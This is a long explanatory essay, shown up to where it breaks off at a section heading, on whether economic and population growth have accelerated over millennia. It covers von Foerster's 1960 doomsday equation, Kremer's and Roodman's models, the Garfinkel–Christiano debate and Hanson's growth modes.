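# Has economic growth been accelerating for thousands of years? Long-run trends and how far they depend on the period fitted

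## The 1960 population forecast and the equation behind it

Researchers have studied how the world's population and output have changed over centuries and millennia. Output here means gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. Good statistics cover only recent history, so for earlier periods researchers rely on estimates, some of which go back 10,000 years or more. The estimates show very slow growth for thousands of years, then faster growth, and much faster growth in the last few centuries. Some researchers have fitted a single smooth curve to the whole record, and several of these curves rise to infinity this century. Others doubt that a single curve describes the past or has any bearing on the future.

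The best-known curve of this kind, and one of the oldest, comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), an article in the journal Science that fitted an equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves; Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. Their equation implied that if the population went on growing as it had over those two millennia, it would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. Much of the later work on world output still uses the equation in one form or another.

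### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the proportional increase per year. A town of 1,000 people that gains 20 in a year grows at 2 percent. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. At a constant growth rate, it equals about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate, which gives 69 years at 1 percent and 35 years at 2 percent. Growth at a constant rate is called exponential growth. The additions get larger each year, but the doubling time stays the same, and the population is finite at every date.

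Von Foerster and his students started from the case in which people do not affect one another. The growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, and in this case it does not depend on the number of people. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, an economic study written at the funder Open Philanthropy, points out that exponential growth requires no theory of how people affect one another, because two towns that each grow at 2 percent also grow at 2 percent when counted together. In reality, people compete for land and food and copy each other's inventions, and both make the growth rate depend on the number of people.

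Population models in 1960 usually assumed that individuals compete. If crowding lowers the growth rate in proportion to numbers, the population follows the S-shaped logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes follow it reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that in humans the growth rate instead rises with population, so growth accelerates. They argued that creatures that can communicate form coalitions, and that at the limit the whole population acts like one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may be better at holding off hazards and improving its own living conditions. As evidence, they briefly cited urbanization and the spread of mass communication.

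Growth whose rate itself rises is superexponential, and its doubling times shorten. The simplest way to write it down is

growth rate = s × size^B

where s is a constant and B is the scale effect, the strength with which size feeds back on growth. Doubling the size multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. With B = 0 the multiplier is 1 and growth is exponential. With B = 0.5 each doubling of size raises the growth rate by about 41 percent. With B = 1 the growth rate is proportional to size, and this case has the name hyperbolic growth (some authors use the word for any positive B). A negative B makes growth slow down as size increases. The 1960 article has the same equation with the exponent written as 1/k; the form with B is Roodman's.

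### Why any positive B gives infinity at a finite date

One can see the result without calculus. Suppose that the first doubling takes D years. The population is then twice as large, so at every stage of the next doubling the growth rate is 2^B times what it was at the corresponding stage of the first. The second doubling therefore takes D/2^B years, the third D/4^B, and so on. Each is shorter than the last by the same factor, and a series of that sort has a finite sum:

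D + D/2^B + D/4^B + … = D / (1 − 2^(−B))

Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. For B = 1 the whole series takes 2D, so only D remains after the first doubling. For a weak scale effect of B = 0.1 it takes about 15D. The date when the series ends moves further off as B shrinks, but it disappears only at B = 0, where all doublings take equally long.

The exact solution takes a few more lines. Write y for size and t for time. The growth rate is the yearly increase dy/dt divided by y, so the equation becomes

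dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

Now follow the quantity u = y^(−B) instead of y. For B = 1 this is the reciprocal, 1/y. It gets smaller as the population gets larger, and by the chain rule its rate of change is

du/dt = −B × y^(−B−1) × dy/dt = −sB

Everything that depended on y has cancelled. The quantity u falls by the same amount every year, in a straight line, and a falling straight line reaches zero. When u is zero, y is infinite. If y₀ is the size at the start, with time counted from there, u begins at y₀^(−B) and hits zero at

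t_c = y₀^(−B) / (sB)

This t_c is the singularity date, the date at which a fitted superexponential curve becomes infinite. Since u equals sB(t_c − t) at every moment before it, turning u back into y gives the solution:

y = (sB(t_c − t))^(−1/B)

It follows too that the growth rate at any moment is 1 / (B(t_c − t)). Once B and the date are fixed, the time remaining determines the growth rate completely. In the hyperbolic case each doubling uses up exactly half of the time that is left. (The rule of 0.69 divided by the growth rate overstates the doubling time here, because the rate does not hold still while the doubling is under way.)

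No population can follow such a curve to the end. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) reports that demographers objected, among other things, that the human population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. On the 1960 curve, the doubling time drops below nine months in the spring of 2025, at a population of roughly 120 billion. The equation was therefore certain to fail before November 2026, but when and how it would fail remained open.

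### The fitted formula

Von Foerster and his students collected their estimates from the reference shelf: encyclopedias, almanacs, a League of Nations yearbook, a United Nations bulletin and a few demographic studies. They threw out figures that seemed to be copies of one another and left the year 1958 out of the calculation. Then they fitted three numbers by least squares, the method that makes the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. The result was

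N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with N the number of people and t the calendar year. The exponent 0.99 is their k, so B is about 1.01, and with a stated error of 0.009 on k the fit is close to a pure hyperbola. The typical gap between data and curve was about 7 percent.

They gave the date an error of plus or minus 5.5 years, which measures how precisely the estimates determine t_c if the equation is right and stays right. Giving t_c to two decimals of a year narrows the date only to a window of about four days, 12 to 16 November, which includes Friday the 13th. Roodman finds it unclear how anyone carried out a nonlinear fit of this kind in the age of the slide rule. He suspects that the three chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the other parameters around it. That would not change the curve much, but it is a reason not to rely on the second decimal.

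The article also claims that Charlemagne could have predicted the doomsday date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the population evidence of their own times. If so, the acceleration did not depend on the twentieth century alone. However, the article doesn't show the calculations, and no one in Charlemagne's day had world population figures. The article also describes the forecast as a short extrapolation, since doomsday lay only 4 percent beyond the last observation. That is true in calendar years, but in terms of growth the extrapolation is very long. The fitted curve rises from about 95 million people at the start of the era to 2.8 billion in 1960, a little under five doublings, and then doubles infinitely many times in the remaining 67 years.

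The formula also has problems when run backwards. It puts about 200,000 people on Earth a million years ago, which is conceivable, but it puts the first single human some 200 billion years ago, far longer ago than any accepted age of the universe. Von Foerster and his students reported this themselves, and conceded that the assumption of communicating individuals loses its meaning so far back.

### How the forecast fared

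The formula gives 2.79 billion people in 1960, 3.59 billion in 1975, 5.03 billion in 1990, 6.88 billion in 2000 and 26.6 billion in 2020. The table compares it with the record in years with an available population figure or milestone. Most of the milestones come from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The figures for 1980 and 2024 come from EIKE's *Es ist soweit! Laut Science Magazine* (2026), an article on a German campaign site. It takes the 1980 figure from a letter Stuart Umpleby wrote to Science in 1987 and the 2024 figure from the United Nations.

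| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded population (billions) | Recorded ÷ formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.83 | about 1 | 1.2 |
| 1927 | 1.88 | 2 | 1.07 |
| 1974 | 3.52 | 4 | 1.14 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.41 | 1.11 |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5 | 1.07 |
| 2022 | 37.3 | 8 | 0.21 |
| mid-2024 | 76 | 8.2 | 0.11 |

(Formula values are for the start of the year, except the last.)

For a generation after publication, the real population was larger than the "absurd" curve implied. Alan MacEachern, a historian at Western University in Ontario quoted in The Week, says the population began to fall behind the curve around 1993, halfway to doomsday. In the abstract of a talk, the mathematician Brad Willms says it was still ahead at the halfway mark, which he places in 1994 (Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*). After that, the curve rose more steeply than the population did.

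Thirty-odd years of success is weaker support for the equation than it seems. From 1960 to 1990 the formula rises by a factor of 1.8, as would steady exponential growth at just under 2 percent a year. A head count in 1990 could therefore provide little evidence for a hyperbola over an exponential. The two curves diverge noticeably only when t_c is close, which is when the hyperbola failed.

Population size is also a slow indicator. It adds up all past growth, so it can stay above a curve long after the growth rate has dropped below the curve's. The growth rate gave grounds to drop the equation by the 1980s at the latest, a decade before actual population fell below the curve. According to the UN-based figures in EIKE's article, world population growth peaked in 1963 at about 2.3 percent a year, when the formula implied only about 1.5 percent. Between the four-billion mark in 1974 and the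 five-billion mark in 1987, actual growth averaged about 1.7 percent a year, against 2.15 percent on the curve, so the lead in the last column of the table was already shrinking. By 2023, actual growth was down to about 0.9 percent, while the formula implied about 26 percent.

Harold Dorn, an early critic, wrote in Science in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Population totals took about three decades longer than he expected to show that the forecast was unreliable. However, the population growth rate reached its all-time peak at about the time he was writing, which partly supports his criticism.

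In the autumn of 2026, around the forecast date, the specialists whom journalists consulted agreed that the forecast had failed but disagreed somewhat about how excusable it was. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller and Columbia universities, told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". In Cohen's view, nobody in 1960 knew that growth was about to peak. Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, was harsher. He told the magazine that there had never been any reason to expect such growth to continue, and that population specialists knew this at the time. He argued that the boom came from more children surviving, not from people having more children, and that death rates can fall only so far.

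Both may be right, since they are answering different questions. Demographers had good reason to reject a runaway curve, and letters to Science in the months after publication called it ridiculous. But knowing that growth must slow some day is much weaker than knowing that it will slow within a few years, and Cohen's remark is about the second. Spears's point is more damaging for anyone who wants to use the equation today. A curve can track total population closely for centuries even if the cause its inventors gave is wrong or incomplete, and it may then fail when the real cause stops operating.

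Von Foerster may not have meant the forecast seriously. He had trained as a stage magician in Austria, and in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern reports finding a less funny early version of the line about great-great-grandchildren being "squeezed to death" in his papers, in which they choked. When Science forwarded him a letter about the article, he wrote a withering rebuttal, then had to revise it in a hurry when he learned the letter was a joke. In public he defended the work seriously, and he never returned to demography. According to Tribune Online's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026), MacEachern sees it as an ordinary scientific article with an extraordinary title and conclusion, and thinks the absurdity served a serious purpose.

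The text supports him. The forecast's subtitle contains an "if", and the article ends by proposing taxes or legislation to break the trend by holding families to slightly more than two children on average. That proposal would make little sense if the trend were certain to continue. After 1960, the condition in the subtitle was not met. Whether the article described the previous two millennia accurately is a separate question, which depends on the quality of its data.

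### What a good fit can show

A baseline is the stretch of history to which someone fits a curve, defined by its first date, its last date and the spacing of the observations. For the 1960 forecast, it ran from the time of Christ to the 1950s and had 24 estimates before 1958 was excluded. The equation doesn't determine any of these choices, and different choices can give different answers.

*The World Population Singularity*, an exercise Allen Downey wrote for readers of a programming textbook, fits a curve to population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 1950. By trial and error, Downey arrived at a hyperbola of almost the same form as the one from 1960. He apparently didn't know of the earlier equation, since he writes that he could find no previous work proposing such a model. His curve becomes infinite in 2100, about 73 years later than von Foerster's. Part of the gap may come from his fitting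 by eye. The longer period may also contribute, because it includes several thousand years of very slow growth, and a single curve that has to pass near those points as well may end up too flat at the recent end. The latest data points do lie above Downey's curve and climb more steeply. The curve also fits poorly before 4000 BCE, although the estimates for that period are so rough that this may not mean much.

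Two people can therefore fit the same kind of curve to human population, both find the match impressive, and disagree about the date of the singularity by a human lifetime. This disagreement matters little for summarizing the past but a great deal for forecasting, because nearly all of the growth on such a curve happens close to its end date.

The question is now more open for world output than for population. World output is population multiplied by output per person, and output per person could in principle keep accelerating after population has stopped doing so. Roodman fits a version of the same equation, with randomness added, to gross world product since 10,000 BCE and obtains a positive B and an explosion around the middle of this century. He calls that outcome crazy on its face but argues that the fit may still carry information. The 1960 case leaves open what a good fit to a long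 past shows about the shape of the process and about its future, both for his curve and for every other of its type.

Researchers have given three answers. The first is that growth has followed a single accelerating curve since prehistory, with the farming and industrial revolutions as small deviations from it, and that the steadier growth of recent times may be only a pause. The second, which the economist Robin Hanson modeled in 2000, is that history consists of a few long periods, each with its own roughly constant growth rate, and that fitting a smooth curve hides the jumps between them. The third is that growth did accelerate but has stopped doing so. Population growth has been falling since the 1960s, and income per person in the United States has grown at much the same rate for two centuries.

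## The view that growth has followed one accelerating curve

Von Foerster and his students gave only a loose reason why a larger population should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer gave the single curve a firmer basis in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), where he derived the same kind of equation from two assumptions familiar to economists. He assumed that more people produce more ideas, and that for most of history better ideas allowed more people to live. Each assumption is fairly modest, but together they imply that growth speeds up.

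### How ideas and population feed each other

Any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough at once, even though each plough can work only one field at a time. The cost of inventing the plough also doesn't depend on how many people use the idea. Economists call this property nonrivalry. Following the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon, Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. On this assumption, two million people come up with twice as many inventions as one million, and everyone can use all of them, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population.

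The other assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that when better farming lifts income above subsistence, the population grows and crowds the land until income falls back to where it started. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, use differences between countries to examine the claim that better technology brought only temporary gains in income per person, and eventually a larger but not significantly richer population. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, describes this pattern, with living standards rising very little for thousands of years while technology and population grew. Consumption per person then rose sharply in less than two centuries.

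The derivation is short. Let A be the level of technology, P the population and c land's share of output, with the amount of land fixed. Then

output = A × P^(1−c)

Because c is positive, doubling the population on the same land less than doubles output. Income per person is output divided by P, or A × P^(−c). If population always adjusts until income equals a subsistence level m, then

A = m × P^c

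so technology grows at c times the rate of population. Kremer considers one-third a generous figure for c. At that value, a 1 percent improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3 percent more people. The assumption about ideas gives

growth rate of A = g × P

where g is the inventiveness of the average person. Putting the two together,

growth rate of P = (g/c) × P

This is the 1960 equation with a scale effect of exactly B = 1. Von Foerster and his students chose its form because it fitted the data, whereas Kremer derives it from assumptions about land, ideas and births that one can check separately.

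The prediction that a larger population brings faster growth applies to the world as a whole, or to regions that have no contact with each other. It does not imply that populous countries should grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but can use inventions from everywhere.

Kremer also relaxed the assumption about research. Existing technology may make new inventions easier, or it may make them harder because people find the easy ones first. Following a proposal by Charles Jones, he wrote the yearly addition to technology as

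g × P × A^φ

In the simple version φ is 1. If φ is 0, a given number of people adds the same absolute amount of technology each year, whatever is already known, and if φ is negative, each advance makes the next one harder. The scale effect then becomes

B = 1 − c × (1 − φ)

If φ is 0 and c is one-third, B is still two-thirds, so growth accelerates even under fairly pessimistic assumptions about research. If φ is too low, however, growth doesn't accelerate, and recent estimates of φ may be that low.

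In the full version of the model, population growth eventually stops accelerating. Populations can grow only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, births no longer keep up and income per person rises. Kremer assumed, in line with surveys of the evidence, that people with high incomes have fewer children. Rising incomes therefore cause population growth to peak and then decline, which is roughly what has happened since the 1960s.

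### Kremer's regression and the isolated continents

Kremer took estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990 and calculated the average growth rate between each estimate and the next, 37 rates in all. He then tested how well the population at the start of each interval explains growth over that interval. In the simplest version of this test, each additional billion people is associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. The fitted line puts growth close to zero when population is zero, as his model implies.

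Kremer also estimated the exponent, B, from the data. Leaving out the 1970s and 1980s, when falling birth rates may already have affected the figures, he obtained 1.22 with a standard error of 0.112. That puts B between about 1.0 and 1.4, well above zero, the value for exponential growth. With those two decades included, the estimate was 1.03. In both cases he gave longer intervals more weight; without the weighting, the estimates were 0.91 up to 1960 and 1.43 for the full period. He advised taking all of them "with a grain of salt", because a fairly wide range of exponents fits almost equally well.

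The regression tests the distant past less well than its million-year span suggests. In Kremer's data, about five million people were alive in 5000 BCE, and over the next thousand years that number grew by 0.034 percent a year. The fitted line gives about 0.003 percent for a population of that size, less than a tenth as much. This error hardly affects the fit, because both rates are tiny next to the 2 percent growth of the 1960s. When Kremer dropped the data from before 200 BCE, the slope barely changed. The result therefore shows mainly that population and its growth rate rose together over the last two thousand years, and is weaker evidence on whether the same relation held among early farmers.

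The population curve alone also cannot show that population growth caused the acceleration. Kremer points out that technology could have sped up its own growth regardless of the number of people, and that population would follow the same path if φ were about 4. He rejects this because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, and with φ at 4 it would then have grown eight times as fast, which nobody observed. φ could have been high for millennia and fallen recently, but Kremer finds that less plausible, and it is a less simple explanation.

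His most original evidence doesn't use the world time series. Around 10,000 BCE the ice sheets melted, and rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometer. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, and about 0.36 people per square kilometer. Australia had hunter-gatherers, at 0.026 people per square kilometer. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island everyone had died out. If technology had nothing to do with population, there would be a one in 24 chance of the four regions still inhabited ranking in order of size.

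That is suggestive, but there are only five cases, and a large landmass also has more species to domesticate and a wider range of climates, regardless of how many inventors it has. The model predicts the densities less well than their ranking. When Kremer set the strength of the feedback so that the model reproduced the Old World's density in 1500, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometer for the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate of the actual density. This also required feedback more than six times as strong as in his world regression. Kremer acknowledges both mismatches and lists possible reasons, including an underestimate of the population in 10,000 BCE and the simplicity of his research equation.

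### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman wrote his study of world output in 2020, with data to 2019, and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. He kept Kremer's basic idea but objected to the statistics. Kremer's regression treats growth in each interval as the model's prediction plus an independent random error. Suppose that is correct for five-year intervals. A plague in the first five years leaves fewer people, and in an accelerating model fewer people means slower growth in the next five. This effect compounds over ten years, so ten-year growth cannot also be a prediction plus an independent error. Kremer's regression applies the assumption to intervals ranging from ten years to 700,000, though it can hold for at most one length. Roodman calls this internally inconsistent and suspects that it leads researchers to underestimate how often extreme outcomes occur.

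Kremer had noticed part of the problem. In a footnote he wrote that an explicitly random model would bring further complications, because the size of the shocks would affect the expected path of population. Roodman built such a model. In informal terms it is

growth rate = s × size^B + δ + shock

The first term is the feedback described earlier. The second, δ, is a constant rate of gain or loss. A negative δ represents depreciation, such as tools wearing out and people forgetting skills. A new shock at every instant changes the size of the economy, and so changes all later growth. Because the shocks arrive continuously, the same model applies to an interval of a week or a millennium.

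With depreciation but no shocks, an economy below a threshold size shrinks toward nothing, and one above it grows to infinity in finite time. With shocks, either can happen from any starting size. The equation can still be solved exactly, again by following size^(−B) instead of size. To make this possible, Roodman had to tie the size of the shocks to the other terms in a particular way, and he concedes that this restriction may misstate how random history was.

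To compare the two methods, Roodman used his fitted model to generate many artificial histories, each starting from an output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. He recorded each at 36 dates spaced like the real ones, then tested how well both methods recovered the true B. Estimates from Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.136, against 0.05 for Roodman's. On average, Kremer's method overestimated B by about 0.02, while Roodman's had almost no error. Roodman acknowledges that his method was bound to do better because the histories came from his own model, but the test does measure the size of the difference. If his model is right, Kremer's method is considerably less precise but not far off on average.

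The choice of method probably does not explain why Kremer and Roodman get such different exponents. When Roodman applied his model to population since 10,000 BCE, B was about half of Kremer's 1.03, and a bias of 0.02 cannot account for that difference. The dates and figures they used must matter more, including the three further decades of slowing population growth in Roodman's data.

Roodman's main results are for gross world product. He mildly prefers the fit that uses estimates from 10,000 BCE onward and only one observation per decade after 1950, because yearly figures may contain short-lived swings that pull B down. This fit gives B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of world output raises the feedback term by a little under half. In simulations that start from actual output in 2019, half of the futures reach infinity by 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either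 way. The estimated probability that this explosion never happens is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the explosion only a possibility.

That number depends on the fitted equation being true. In the simulated histories, chance makes an enormous difference to when growth explodes. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a less technical account of the same work, shows twenty simulations that all begin in 10,000 BCE. One explodes by 3000 BCE, and others still have not by 5000 CE. Actual output stays mostly near the middle of the simulated range, although it fits less well in the nineteenth century and since 1960.

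Recent growth has been slower than a single accelerating curve implies. On a smooth curve with B = 0.55 and a singularity in 2047, growth in 2019 would be about 6.5 percent a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of about 3.7 percent a year. The curve also passes $500 trillion in 2037, almost seven times the output of 2019. To reach that level, the world economy would have to grow by an average of more than 10 percent a year from 2019 to 2037.

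### Why steady growth is harder to explain

American income per person has grown by a steady 1.7 percent or so a year over the last two centuries, and anyone who looks only at that period will find the projection absurd. Roodman replies that economic theory explains acceleration better than it explains this steadiness.

A whiteboard example in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* shows how growth can accelerate when people invest in technology as well as in labor, capital and skills. An economy starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to raise every input to two units. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, like building a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology doubles it again, so output is 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input gains four units instead of one, and output becomes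 6 × 6 = 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second, and it would grow 49-fold in the third. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have been 2, 4 and 8 over the three generations, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Robert Solow's model from the 1950s, on which much of modern growth theory builds, avoids the explosion because technology and labor grow at fixed rates set outside the model. The economy then settles into constant growth. Roodman argues that Solow in effect assumed this result. He worked through a family of such models in which output feeds back into every input, including technology. In these models, growth stays constant and positive only if the parameters balance exactly. Otherwise, it either accelerates without limit or turns into decay.

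Jones has proposed population growth as the most natural source of steady economic growth. If φ is below 1 and population grows at a constant rate n, technology eventually grows at the constant rate n/(1 − φ). Roodman objects that American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed much the same. This is a fair objection to the simplest version of Jones's account, but it shows only that the steadiness lacks a good explanation. A pattern that has lasted two hundred years may continue even if economists cannot explain it.

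The fall in birth rates is a more serious problem for the single curve. In Kremer's model, growth accelerates because extra output leads to extra people, who then have extra ideas. In most of the world, extra output no longer leads to extra people. If φ is below 1 and population growth settles at a steady rate, Kremer's full model predicts that growth in technology and income will too. His theory can therefore explain a long acceleration without implying that output will explode. An explosion would require something else to take over the role that population growth used to play.

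The physicists Paolo Sibani and Steen Rasmussen (2020), in *Human wealth evolution*, tried a version of the feedback that doesn't depend on the number of people. They assumed that societies spend part of their wealth on better communication, from printing presses to the internet, and that people who interact more produce more wealth. Their equation is close to a hyperbola in income per person. They fitted it to eight centuries of data and got singularity dates of 2026 for the United Kingdom, 2045 for France and 2023 for Sweden. The Swedish date has passed, and a hyperbola ending then would have required growth of 10 percent a year in 2013 and 20 percent in 2018, far above Sweden's actual growth. Sibani and Rasmussen note that the fitted trend overshoots the data near the present.

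### What Roodman takes infinity to mean

Defenders of the single curve do not expect infinite output. Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the model omits something that is negligible until growth is very fast. He suggests three such omissions: the time inventions take to spread, changes in what people consume and invest as circumstances change, and the physical limit on usable energy from the sun and the Earth's interior.

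Correcting the first would not change much, because output would still become gigantic. Accounting for natural resources could matter more. Roodman ran a simulation in which resources renew themselves slowly and economic activity depletes them. The economy took off about a thousand years sooner than in the version without depletion, because the renewal helped growth at first. Then resources collapsed and output fell to zero. He doesn't offer this as a forecast, but it shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without output going to infinity. The infinite output in some models is therefore not enough reason to dismiss all models of this type.

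He concludes from the exercise that the human economy is unstable over the long run. Output might rise enormously, and he considers artificial intelligence the most plausible cause, since it could do for thinking what engines did for muscle. Output might also crash. This conclusion is much easier to defend than a date in 2047 but much harder to test, because either a boom or a collapse would confirm it. Only a long period of steady growth would count against it, and he allows that the present steadiness could be a pause lasting a century or more.

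### Two objections to the mechanism

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, reviewed the premodern evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. Much of his argument concerns the quality of the ancient data, but he also raises two objections to Kremer's theory.

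He reports that the model may no longer predict accelerating growth if a key parameter is estimated from more recent data. This could happen through φ in the formula for B. Roodman cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the productivity of research in the United States between 1930 and 2015, which implies a φ of about −2.1, meaning that new ideas have become much harder to find. With that value and a land share of one-third, B = 1 − c × (1 − φ) is slightly below zero, so the model no longer predicts acceleration. With a land share of 0.1, which Kremer uses when he adds capital to the model, B is about 0.7 and the model still predicts acceleration.

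So the prediction depends heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured for the ancient world. Land surely mattered more to early farmers than a share of 0.1 suggests, which favors Garfinkel. But the difficulty of research in twentieth-century America is a doubtful guide to the difficulty of improving a plough. Kremer calculated a φ of 0.4, but only by assuming that B equals 1, so his figure isn't independent support.

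Roodman's model, in which capital and skills also grow with output, is more robust. With his illustrative parameters, it stays explosive until the corresponding φ falls to −9, and he converts the American estimates to a φ of only −3. Working backward from his B of 0.55, he obtains a φ of about 0.2 over the whole of history and concludes that ideas have not clearly become harder to find over the long run. That inference depends on the single curve being correct. If growth instead rose in a few jumps for unrelated reasons, the fitted B would not be evidence about research.

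Garfinkel also objects that the model probably overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. He describes his reading on the history of agriculture as shallow, so this point is tentative. In his view, farming populations grew mainly because people cleared land, spread crops and animals to new places, bred better varieties, accumulated things like draft animals, and made small improvements in technique through practice. Some of that is innovation in Kremer's sense, but clearing a forest with existing methods is not. The pace of clearing depends on how much suitable land is left, and a larger world population doesn't automatically speed it up.

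Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended the single curve in the comments on Garfinkel's essay. He argued that in most fields people learn by doing, talk to each other and gradually improve the technology they inherited, which should produce continuous but very noisy progress. A model with three separate growth rates needs more parameters than a noisy accelerating curve, so any particular version of it should require more evidence. He also argued that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the figures are better, and that three constant rates describe that period badly. He thinks people take the idea of separate revolutions seriously mostly because it is the traditional story.

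Christiano agrees that population estimates between the years 1 and 1500 are too noisy to settle much, and he doesn't trust the singularity dates that come out of Roodman's model. He concludes from history that growth has sped up at irregular times, after waits that are short when the economy is already growing fast. Each doubling of world output therefore brings a significant chance of another acceleration. He answers "maybe, maybe not" when considering whether one is coming soon, but he considers even that an important correction for anyone who assumes that the future will resemble the last few decades.

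Garfinkel replied that he would be surprised if one variable, a noise term and a few fixed parameters captured ten thousand years of economic history, because those years look so varied to him. He also fitted Kremer's type of equation to population figures up to 1700 and got an exponent between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes exponential growth. He put little weight on the result because the data are so bad.

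Christiano's argument from simplicity is a reasonable starting point, but it is strongest for the centuries after 1500, when nobody disputes that growth accelerated. For early farming, Kremer's own results partly support Garfinkel. One of Kremer's tests pointed to extra growth before 200 BCE that population size did not explain, which he suggested might have come from people settling new land.

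## The view that growth rose in a few separate steps

Historians have long divided the human past into hunting, farming and industry, usually without fitting an equation to it. Hanson turned this division into a model of world output in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He assumed that output has several parts, each growing exponentially at its own constant rate, so total growth speeds up only when a faster part outgrows a slower one. A growth mode is a long period in which one part makes up most of output, so the whole economy grows at roughly that part's rate.

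### How a small, fast sector takes over

Suppose that farming is nearly the whole economy and doubles every 900 years, while a new sector one-millionth its size doubles every 15 years. Total growth is the average of the two growth rates, weighted by each sector's share of output. It starts at the farming rate, about 0.08 percent a year. After 200 years the new sector has grown ten-thousandfold but is still only about 1 percent of the economy, and total growth is 0.12 percent. About a century later the two sectors are the same size, and the economy grows by 2.3 percent a year. After roughly another century the new sector is 99 percent of the economy, and total growth is 4.6 percent. Total growth therefore stays very low for centuries and then rises sharply, even though each sector grows at a constant rate.

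Fast-growing sectors are common, but Hanson points out that nearly all slow down as the size of the surrounding economy limits them. In his account, only a handful in two million years kept growing at the same rate until the whole economy grew that fast too. He suggests that science may have been such a sector for the industrial era. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. He considers this only weak evidence.

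### Hanson's fitted modes

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output, most of them from the economist Brad De Long, who had derived the early ones from population figures. Only two of the 54 date from before 10,000 BCE, so the steady growth of the hunting era is close to an assumption. A sum of four exponentials fitted the series with an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004.

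One of the four modes, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious historical meaning. It seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a plain sum. Hanson therefore tried a formula that lets each change be sharp or gradual. With x for the old part of the economy and y for the new one,

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, this is the plain sum. The switch is sharper when a is larger, as when two ways of living compete for the same land and workers, and very gradual when a is close to zero, as when each helps the other. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and a = 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. This model has as many adjustable numbers as the sum of four exponentials and fits slightly better, and Hanson prefers it.

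| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest part from | Doubling time, preferred version | Largest part from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11 percent a year, about three times the actual rate between 2000 and 2019. Hanson explains the gap by saying that the change to industry was still under way when he wrote. His fitted values imply total growth of about 0.5 percent a year in 1700, 1.1 percent in 1800, 2.5 percent in 1900 and 5 percent in 2000. The rate roughly doubles every century, so for the modern era the "step" looks much like continuous acceleration.

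To test the models' forecasts, Hanson refitted both using only data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only a 22-fold increase, because it had industry overtaking farming in 2060 instead of 2020. Its doubling time for industry barely changed, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that the growth rates are more reliable than the dates. The 35-fold forecast is impressive, though he had chosen four modes after seeing the twentieth century.

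The preferred version has done worse on the years since 2000, which are a fairer test. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson repeated that the world was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. Like the single curve, his model predicted faster recent growth than the world has had. Its fitted values put growth at about 5.5 percent a year by 2020, but actual growth averaged about 3.7 percent over the previous two decades.

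### A next mode that doubles in weeks

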